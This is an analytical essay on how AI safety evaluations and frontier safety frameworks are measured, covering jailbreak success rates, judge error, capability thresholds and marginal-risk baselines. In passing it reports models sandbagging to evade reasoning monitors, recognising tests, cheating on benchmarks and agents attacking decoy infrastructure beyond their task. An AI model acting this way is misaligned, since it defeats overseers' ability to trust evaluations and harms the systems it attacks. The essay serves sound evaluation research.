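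Chouldechova and colleagues observed the effect of such patterns when they gave 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models and collected 49 responses to each request at each of 49 randomness settings. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% at all but the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random. At the less random settings, the models complied with some requests nearly every time and with others almost never. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, making at least one success in 49 responses more likely for them.

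One study tested how much of the success credited to sophisticated methods was due to repetition. A Llama 2 model received 160 requests in their original form, 50 times each, and complied at least once with 83% of them. In an earlier study that tested 17 methods, also with about 50 attempts per request, the best method reached 88% on this model and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, anyone who reports a new method on the basis of its best attempt should show that it beats plain repetition.

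### The requests and the judge

Two rates can estimate comparable things and still measure them badly. The 160 requests were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in the political activities category against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly allowed. On a test like this, a system that refuses harmless questions will look safer than one that answers them.

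The judge can make mistakes too. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of true successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is then

tα + f(1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give a calculated example of two systems with the same true rate, 50%, and a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each. The measured rates are 46% for A and 60% for B. Error rates that fit this description are:

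| Per 100 responses | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True successes | 50 | 50 |
| Successes the judge recognises | 38 (t = 0.76) | 45 (t = 0.9) |
| Failures it counts as successes | 8 (f = 0.16) | 15 (f = 0.3) |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes 20 mistakes on each system, but on A it mostly marks successes as failures, while on B it mostly marks failures as successes. The 14-point gap between the systems therefore comes entirely from the judge's mistakes.

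If t and f were the same for both systems, the measured gap would be (t − f) times the true gap. A judge with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 would shrink every difference by 40% but wouldn't reverse the order. A faulty answer key similarly distorts a ranking only if it affects the systems unequally. However, a judge's error rates do sometimes differ between systems. The researchers cite a study in which two judges often mistook a harmless habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour but rarely made this mistake with other models. The researchers recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each system.

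### Turning a contrast into a level

Some absolute results require only one documented case. If testers record a system helping with something it should have refused, they have proved that this can happen, and they don't need to compare it with a second system or measure a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red teaming from their criticism.

To say how often a system does something, an evaluator has to define the situations the rate covers. Kempf and colleagues had found that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used tables more than the stable version, so they counted the answers that contained tables. The rates were 0.7% for the stable version and 13.9% for the preview. Both are absolute results, because neither depends on the other model. They apply to the study's prompts, which came from a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Both rates would probably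 be much higher on requests for product comparisons.

A system's overall rate of misbehavior depends on the mix of situations it faces, just as a test score depends on the mix of questions. A system that misbehaves in 10% of programming tasks and 1% of ordinary conversations has an overall rate of 2.8% if programming makes up a fifth of its work, and 8.2% if it makes up four fifths.

Counting tables is easy for a computer, but deciding whether an answer is harmful requires a judge, and the judge needs calibration. For instance, experts could label a sample of each system's responses, and the evaluator could estimate t and f by comparing the judge's verdicts with theirs. Solving the formula for the true rate gives

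α = (measured rate − f)/(t − f).

This is (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for system B above and (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for system A. The correction gives the right level for both systems and removes the false difference between them. In practice, t and f are also estimates, so the corrected rate is less certain than the raw rate appears to be.

An evaluator can also look for absolute levels from the start. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang et al., 2026) defines a behaviour by comparing one model with a fixed bound. An example is the claim that more than 20% of a model's summaries of a famous novel are longer than 100 words. If 35 summaries out of 100 are that long, the claim is very likely true, because a model with a true rate of 20% would produce at least 35 in fewer than one in 1,000 sets of 100.

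Madras and colleagues also tried five methods in which language models explored a model and reported behaviours on their own judgement. The researchers estimated that, on average, at least 40% of each method's reported behaviours were false, and for some methods nearly all were. Adding a statistical test on new data reduced the share of false reports to around the target of 10%, but also removed about a third of the true discoveries. The researchers warn that a confirmed behaviour may still be specific to the way they generated the prompts.

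Calibration also assumes that experts can agree on the right verdict. The three judges that checked compliance with OpenAI's specification agreed only moderately. Zhang and colleagues read the disputed cases and found that most of the disagreements came from different interpretations of the specification rather than from mistakes. For the requests that divided the OpenAI models most, all five models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer. Labelling more examples won't determine which figure is closer to the truth until someone decides what the specification requires.

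## Fixed thresholds and claims that a system is safe

Even a misbehaviour rate from a well-calibrated judge isn't enough to determine whether a company should release a system, because someone also has to decide how much misbehaviour is acceptable. The leading AI companies have tried to do this in advance by writing thresholds into their safety policies, but most of these thresholds describe what a model can do and don't mention misbehaviour or harm.

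### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish two kinds of limit. A *risk threshold* limits the likelihood and severity of harm. A *capability threshold* names an ability that a company considers too dangerous without extra safeguards. (They also discuss thresholds on the computation that goes into training, such as the 10^25 operations in the EU AI Act, but recommend these only as a first filter.)

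Other industries use risk thresholds directly. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should be at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a plant's risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Both are limits on absolute risk, so an inspector can apply them to one plane or plant without comparing it to others. Koessler and colleagues found no AI company with clear limits of this kind.

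They think risk thresholds are better in principle, because harm is what people want to avoid, but that estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision. They recommend that a company or regulator first set a risk threshold, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and finally look for the capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold.

Suppose a regulator will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a successful attack with a biological weapon. Analysts believe that 50 groups attempt one each year and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, which makes the yearly risk about 1 in 2,000. They believe that a model that can troubleshoot failed experiments would raise each group's chance to 1 in 20,000 and the yearly risk to about 1 in 400. That is over the limit, so "can troubleshoot failed experiments" becomes the capability threshold,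 and a company whose model reaches it must add safeguards that bring the risk back down.

Testers can find out whether a model can troubleshoot experiments, but nobody can test whether 50 is the right number of groups. If only 5 groups try, the yearly risk is 1 in 4,000 even with the model's help, and the threshold is needlessly strict. If 500 try, the risk is already 1 in 200 without the model. Developers use capability as a stand-in for risk mainly because they can't test assumptions like this one.

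Capability thresholds still involve that guess, though. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that such thresholds can contain an unstated tolerance for risk. A company that adopts the troubleshooting threshold has in effect accepted some view of how many groups there are. Raman and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy and advise leaving a margin of safety, but they doubt that risk estimates for rare catastrophes can support a clear line, because the plausible range is so broad.

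According to Koessler and colleagues, writing down the risk limit first still has advantages, because it makes it harder for a company to decide what is acceptable after seeing the estimate and keeps the company from locking in particular safeguards too early. But a company with a numerical limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Glass's complaint that cut-offs are arbitrary also applies to 1 in 1,000 as much as to any pass mark.

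### What a success proves and a failure doesn't

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company's network in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack has 32 steps and would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

Three successes prove that the model can do this in that simulated network with that harness. Its success rate is still uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. This uncertainty hardly matters for a capability threshold, because even at 7%, someone who could try ten times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

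Now suppose the model had failed all ten times. A model with a true success rate of 26% would still do that about one time in twenty, so ten failures couldn't rule out a rate that high. More attempts would narrow the estimate but wouldn't solve the larger problem, which is that a failure shows only that the model didn't complete the attack in that harness. To conclude that the model can't complete it, the evaluator needs reasons to think that the model was trying and that no better harness would have let it succeed.

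The harness can affect scores as much as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, so evaluators work on *elicitation*, drawing out the best performance a model is capable of. For METR (2026)'s evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up its own coding harness. Refusals can also hide an ability, so Anthropic used a variant of Claude Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training to test how well the model could run a covert influence campaign.

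It is harder to know whether a model tried. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called *sandbagging*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors that read its reasoning. So evaluators can't trust a poor result just because the monitors found nothing suspicious, though this finding isn't evidence that Astra sandbags of its own accord.

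Successes need checking as well, because a model can cheat or remember the answer. METR found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. All 20 had become public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that weren't publicly known.

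Memorization does not easily explain how the model found those two flaws. OpenAI is also disclosing them to the software's maintainers, who can confirm that they are real, whereas nobody can confirm that a model is unable to do something by inspecting a single result.

### No failures in 3,000 trials

Claims about safe behaviour usually depend on testers looking for failures and not finding them. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI set up simulations with decoy targets to test whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of the tests. Astra never did, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of tests.

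If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the trials can't show that.

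| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in ten million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | about 1 million |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 10 |

This limit is an absolute result, but it depends on the trials being independent. If 3,000 trials consist of 30 rewordings of each of 100 requests, and a system that is safe on one wording of a request is safe on all of them, the effective number of trials is 100 and the limit is 3%. Retesting old failures is even less informative about new ones. OpenAI reruns the *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that earlier testing uncovered. A clean result shows that the company has fixed those jailbreaks, but they aren't a sample of the ones attackers will think of next.

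The limit also applies only to uses that resemble the test. OpenAI builds many of its safety tests from difficult cases and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. Such a test probably overstates the failure rate for ordinary users, but it may greatly understate the rate for an attacker who keeps trying until something works.

Clean test results are weaker evidence of safety if the model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of them. Only 300 of 3,000 clean trials then give evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, and the upper limit on its failure rate there is 1% instead of 0.1%. In practice, nobody knows the recognition rate precisely. On 9 September, OpenAI revised the Astra system card to say that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and told readers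 to interpret that absence alongside its findings on test awareness.

### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds for hacking. OpenAI counts a model as High if it can develop working attacks on well-defended systems from previously unknown flaws, or meaningfully help with complex and stealthy intrusions. A model is Critical if it can develop such attacks against many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target given only a high-level goal.

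OpenAI's wording about Astra changed in less than four weeks. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the company now believed Astra did meet it.

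"Cannot rule out" describes OpenAI's evidence at least as much as it describes Astra. It can be true of a model that lacks the capability, if testers haven't yet shown this, and it is true of any model that nobody has tested. It is still a sensible trigger for safeguards, because it is hard to prove that a model can't do something. A company that waited for proof of danger would have run the model with weaker protection in the meantime. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring all of the model's agentic work for risky actions.

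The September finding is a claim about the model itself, and the evidence for it is a set of successes, which are absolute results. Astra broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

OpenAI itself defined the level that Astra reached, using words like "many" and "hardened". Whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI made that judgement itself, using benchmarks and expert assessments. In August it had said that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test the model. I don't see much reason to doubt the finding, since it made the model harder for OpenAI to release, and attacks that have been demonstrated are difficult to dispute.

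The decision to release Astra anyway depended on a second claim, that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but no number defines "sufficiently". One piece of evidence is that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests with hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but 8.5% of the requests still got past the model's refusals, and OpenAI relies on classifiers and monitoring to catch those.

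Outsiders have found safeguards harder to check than capabilities. AISI tested GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, and with six hours of expert work found a universal jailbreak that would have given users access to the model's hacking abilities. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem, and that its own outside testers confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. But AISI couldn't verify the final configuration. Transformer concluded that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether GPT-5.5 was safe to release, but added that the model might well be safe.

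### Below the line because a similar model was

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern making known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern making novel ones.

The negative finding is harder to support, and Anthropic supports it partly by comparing Opus 5.5 with another of its models, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed "only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model.

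An argument of this form can be sound. If A is no better than B at making novel weapons, and B is below the threshold, then A is below it too. The argument requires only that A and B be ranked and that somebody has properly tested B against the threshold. Saying that A is "only modestly different" from B is a weaker claim, because small improvements can add up. Suppose a model is 10 points below a threshold and each successor is 3 points better than the last. Each model differs only modestly from its predecessor, but the fourth successor is 2 points above the threshold.

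The shared weaknesses are better evidence because they describe Opus 5.5 itself. Anthropic says they limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts. If making a novel weapon requires such experts, the weaknesses are evidence that Opus 5.5 does not reach the CB-2 threshold, regardless of how capable Mythos 5.1 is.

Earlier in the year, Anthropic (2026) had also relied on comparison in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which concluded that catastrophic risks remained low and that the model did not advance beyond Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 opens its risk findings with the claim that the model is not more capable "overall" than Claude Fable 5. But a model that is no more capable overall can still be better at something dangerous. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, finds the general approach reasonable but observes that Opus 5 looked marginally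 better on virology than the stronger Mythos 5.

### What "low" means

Anthropic also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers didn't intend, as "low". Rating risk rather than capability fits a change in Anthropic's policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card, the change put less weight on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on overall assessments.

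Unlike aviation's one in a billion, "low" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. Its meaning comes partly from Anthropic's earlier ratings. In a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might take harmful actions on its own, Anthropic called the risk "very low but not negligible". For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic changed the rating from "very low" to "low", and explained that recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. Readers can therefore tell that the rating rose, though not by how much, and that it rose because of doubt rather than a measured rise in misbehaviour.

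Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the reasoning behind the rating. One of its main claims is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". It supports this with four arguments, including ones based on experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones, but it presents two of the four as showing only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

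Weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose the odds of hidden misalignment start at 1 to 4, and each argument divides them by 3. Four independent arguments bring the odds down to 1 to 324, or about 0.3%. But if a shared flaw makes all four count for no more than one, the odds fall only to 1 to 12, or about 8%. Anthropic lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken more than one argument at once.

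Outside reviewers have checked some of these findings much more thoroughly than others. METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report with access to an unredacted version (METR, 2026). Its work on Opus 5.5 was narrower. METR had access to the model for ten working days, tested it on five tasks, and looked at the effect on AI research (METR, 2026). Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold and did not assess the model's alignment. These results therefore can't count as independent support for the CB-2 finding or the "low" rating.

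### Twice as fast as what?

The system card for Opus 5.5 says of AI research that Anthropic's internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development". The factor of 2 is a fixed limit, but the quantity it limits is relative. It compares the current pace both with an earlier one ("acceleration") and with the pace Anthropic would have managed without AI ("AI-attributable").

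In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores, measured with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval includes values on both sides of 2. METR also estimated, very tentatively, that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, then a total of 1.9 contains an AI-attributable factor of

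1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72,

which is below the threshold. The total would have to reach 2.25 for AI's part to reach 2, and 2.25 is well inside the interval. In thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra reads the report and Anthropic's policy as meaning that the company has probably already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

The acceleration factor also depends on the choice of models and baseline period. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it included models that Anthropic hasn't released. METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If an index rose by 10 points a year in the baseline period and rises by 19 now, the factor is 1.9, but it would be about 1.6 if normal progress were 12 points a year. All of these factors assume that the index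 has equal intervals, which Lewis disputes.

A fixed baseline period at least does not change. If evaluators instead compared each year with the year before, a company that doubled its pace of research and then kept it there would score 2 in the first year and 1 in the second, even though its research would still be twice as fast as before the doubling.

Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check but argues that the details could help other developers speed up. He also promised a report assessing Anthropic against its own policy.

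### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model. They used phishing as an example. An attacker and an honest office manager might both ask a model for the same polite email urging staff to click on a link. The attacker's email is harmful because of the page behind the link, which the model has no access to. Training the model to refuse would stop the manager too, so the better defences are outside the model, such as software that scans incoming mail.

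When OpenAI released Astra, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced hacking work. Ordinary users got a version with stricter limits, and accounts that OpenAI considered risky got stricter limits still. "Astra is safe" is therefore too vague to be true or false without specifying who has access, with which safeguards and for what purpose. Whether a failure rate is tolerable also depends on how much people use the system and on the consequences of a failure.

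But a model can be separated from the system that makes it safe. If someone steals Astra's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), they get the model without OpenAI's classifiers and account checks. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone who downloads them also gets the model without the developer's safeguards. A model that can't design a novel weapon won't design one for anyone who obtains it. Inability is the only kind of safety that stays with a model wherever it is run, which is a good reason to keep capability thresholds. It is also the hardest kind for testers to prove.

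Other researchers accept that safety depends on use but argue that one can specify the use and then quantify the risk, as aviation does. Test flights alone could not establish a failure rate of one in a billion per flight-hour, since the 3/n rule would require 3 billion flight-hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of non-stop flying by one plane. Engineers can instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of separate systems. If a plane crashes only when three independent systems fail in the same hour, and each fails in at most 1 hour in 1,000, the combined probability is at most one in a billion. Testing each system for 3,000 hours without a failure would be enough to support its 1-in-1,000 figure.

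A developer could make the same argument about refusals, classifiers and monitoring. If each misses one attack in 1,000 and their failures are independent, all three miss only one in a billion. But independence is harder to assume here than for metal fatigue in different parts of a plane, because an attacker looks for a trick that gets past every safeguard at once. If the trick that defeats the first layer usually defeats the others, the combined rate is close to 1 in 1,000, a million times higher than one in a billion.

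Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want to avoid relying on a sample of tests. Their proposal for "guaranteed safe" AI has three parts: a mathematical model of the world the system acts in, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the system meets the specification in that world. The verifier might produce a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of an unacceptable outcome. Either would be an absolute result and would cover situations that no tester had thought of, as long as the world model included them.

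Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example shows how hard that last condition is to meet. Engineers can describe most of the relevant parts of the world for a controller that keeps a chemical reactor within a temperature range. But a world model for a chatbot that drafts emails for anyone who asks would have to include where the links in those emails lead.

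## Risk measured against a baseline

A developer that can't estimate the total risk from its model may still be able to estimate how much the model adds. *Marginal risk* is this addition:

marginal risk = risk with the system − risk at the baseline.

The baseline is a specified situation without the system, such as one where attackers have only a search engine. Absolute risk is the total risk from all sources.

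In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) consider marginal risk generally easier to measure than absolute risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend on context, so there is little evidence about their absolute probability. A comparison can still be informative when that probability is uncertain.

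### What cancels and what doesn't

How much easier the task becomes depends on whether the comparison is a difference or a ratio. Take the regulator who believed that 50 groups a year attempt an attack with a biological weapon, and that a model would raise each group's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000. Add a risk S from states whose laboratories don't need the model. If N is the number of groups, and q₀ and q₁ are their chances without and with the model, then

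marginal risk = (S + Nq₁) − (S + Nq₀) = N(q₁ − q₀).

S cancels, so no estimate of it is needed, but the result still depends on an untestable guess about N. If there are 50 groups, the marginal risk is 1 in 500 per year.

A ratio also removes N. The model makes each group five times as likely to succeed, however many groups there are, and an experiment could in principle measure that factor. But a ratio alone is a poor guide to harm. Koessler and colleagues want the increase stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If heart attacks kill 5 million people a year and sharks kill 6, a 5% rise in each means 250,000 extra deaths a year from heart attacks and about one extra death every three years from sharks.

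Marginal risk is easier to estimate only when it is expressed as a ratio. A limit on harm requires the difference, which still depends on a guess about the number of attackers.

Risk modellers at least make such guesses explicit. In the method described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), they first estimate every step of a scenario as if nobody used language models, drawing on historical frequencies, past incidents and expert review. They then estimate how much the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cybercrime, including ransomware attacks on small companies.

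Modelling a whole scenario can reveal a large increase in risk that tests of single steps would miss. If AI raises the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the share that succeed and the damage per success by 20% each, the expected damage rises by a factor of 1.2⁴, or about 2.1.

Subtracting a baseline doesn't help with every risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend marginal risk for harms that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for new ones, such as an AI system that escapes human control. Without AI, the probability of losing control of an AI system is zero, so marginal risk against a no-AI baseline equals absolute risk and is just as hard to estimate.

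### Choosing the baseline

The result also depends on which baseline the evaluator picks. Suppose that a certain kind of cyberattack has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year if nobody has AI, and that a new model would bring the chance to 2.1%:

| Best tools available to attackers at the baseline | Risk at the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0% | 1.1 points |
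| The models of 2023 | 1.2% | 0.9 points |
| The developer's previous model | 1.8% | 0.3 points |
| A competitor's current model | 2.0% | 0.1 points |

All four marginal risks are correct, and the absolute risk is 2.1% in every row. A reader who sees only "adds 0.1 points" can't tell whether the new model is nearly harmless or the competitor's model has already created most of the risk.

Each baseline suits a different decision. The no-AI baseline is relevant to a government considering rules for the whole industry. The developer's previous model is a sensible baseline for deciding how much retesting an upgrade needs. The competitor's model matters to a company that wants to know what holding back alone would achieve. Evaluators can also compare a system with a person or an existing process, which makes sense when the system would take over the work.

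A company may use different baselines within one policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with laws in California and the EU, sorts models into three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A tier 1 model offers little advantage over search engines and public information, but the framework gives no date for that baseline. A tier 2 model meaningfully helps novices create known biological or chemical threats, compared with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Tier 3 has no baseline and includes any model that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

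The advantage of a baseline fixed to a particular year is that nobody can shift it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, reported in 2025 that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk, before considering safeguards. The Forum also sees drawbacks to this approach, because threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI, and a company that keeps to an old standard while others don't may fall behind.

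The tools of a past year are also difficult to recreate. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so an evaluator who wants to give participants only the tools of 2021 has to remove those answers.

The choice is especially contentious for open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing them with existing tools and proprietary models, since a model that only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds little risk. It reports that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically, and warns that a comparison made on release day can't determine how much harm will follow. Raman and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't justify an open-weight release by comparing it with their own previous one, because they could repeat the argument for every model that follows.

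### Ten small steps

Suppose that the risk of some disaster starts at 1% a year, and that each of ten releases raises it by a tenth. After the tenth, it is

1% × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6%.

Each release is only slightly riskier than the one before it. The first adds 0.1 percentage points and the tenth adds 0.24, so a rule that allowed each release to add up to 0.25 points would let all ten through. A fixed limit of 2% on total risk would stop the eighth release, which would bring the risk to 2.14%.

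The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Raman and colleagues warn that using existing models as the baseline could easily make overall risk grow exponentially, as happens when every release adds the same percentage. A company can also easily get around such a rule by spreading a prohibited one-point increase over four releases.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) describes two kinds of baseline. A *pre-AI* baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by assuming the technology of 2023. A *post-AI* baseline includes the available models that enable the most risk. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they meant. They worry that a shift to post-AI baselines could make each model appear to add little risk while the cumulative risk becomes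 unacceptable.

They recommend that developers state their baseline, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the total before it gets too high. Drift goes unnoticed when people judge each release alone and nobody tracks the total. Stating the baseline would do much to make drift visible if developers also reported differences rather than ratios. In the example, anyone could then add up the ten increases and get 1.6 points, the full increase since the start.

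The running total is harder to keep when several companies release models at once. If two companies each compare their new model with last month's best, both may correctly report that it adds 0.1 points. But the reports don't show the combined increase from both models. It could be 0.1 if attackers need only one of them, or 0.2 or more if the risks add up.

### Six policies that refer to competitors

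Williams and colleagues looked at how companies handle this. Thirteen organisations had published a safety framework by October 2025, and at least six of them referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models:

| Company | Version reviewed | What the company compares its model with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | A developer at or near a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards |
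| OpenAI | April 2025 | A developer with a High or Critical model and no comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Public models with similar capabilities and weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | A world without "this particular model" |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Available tools and information, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Public research and existing tools |

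The six companies differ considerably. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe when they might lower their own protections. Microsoft says only that it considers other tools when judging how dangerous a model is. Amazon may not belong in the count, because its example of an existing tool is internet search, and Williams and colleagues say only that Amazon's wording might include other models.

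Some of these clauses have become broader over time. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. The October 2024 version extended this to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate.

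Google DeepMind's safety framework has come to rely less on comparisons with other developers in one respect and more in another. The February 2025 version made Google's adoption of the protocols partly dependent on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, and the September version dropped that condition. But the February version let Google relax security if its model was no more capable than widely available models that had not "demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". Under the September version, those widely available models need only have weaker security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the September version a lower score for how it defines tolerable risk, because it allows comparisons with competitors to justify deployment.

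Competitors matter to OpenAI even when no rival has triggered its clause. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group that decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient has to consider three things: the model's capabilities and threat model, the safeguards themselves, and the baseline risk from other companies' dangerous models. (The policy's text lists capability and threat model separately, but they concern the same model.)

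A model reaches Meta's "critical" threshold only if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies release models on the same day, and either model is enough to make an attack possible. The attack would still occur if only one of them were removed, so neither model reaches the threshold, even though removing both would prevent the attack.

Courts have faced this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a person who worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the other four mines would have made the worker ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

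These policies keep changing. Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, so the clause above is from an older version. When OpenAI (2026) announced the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May, it said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach. By August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds.

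### When a rival drops its safeguards

Companies that compare themselves with competitors start from the reasonable premise that if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a company's safeguards cost money and annoy its customers without protecting anyone. Anthropic's clause says that in such a case "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". OpenAI's says that a rival's release could limit how much its own safeguards can reduce the risk. Neither clause mentions competitive pressure, though Williams and colleagues think it may be a concern.

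To use the argument properly, a company has to show that the rival's model has the dangerous capability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

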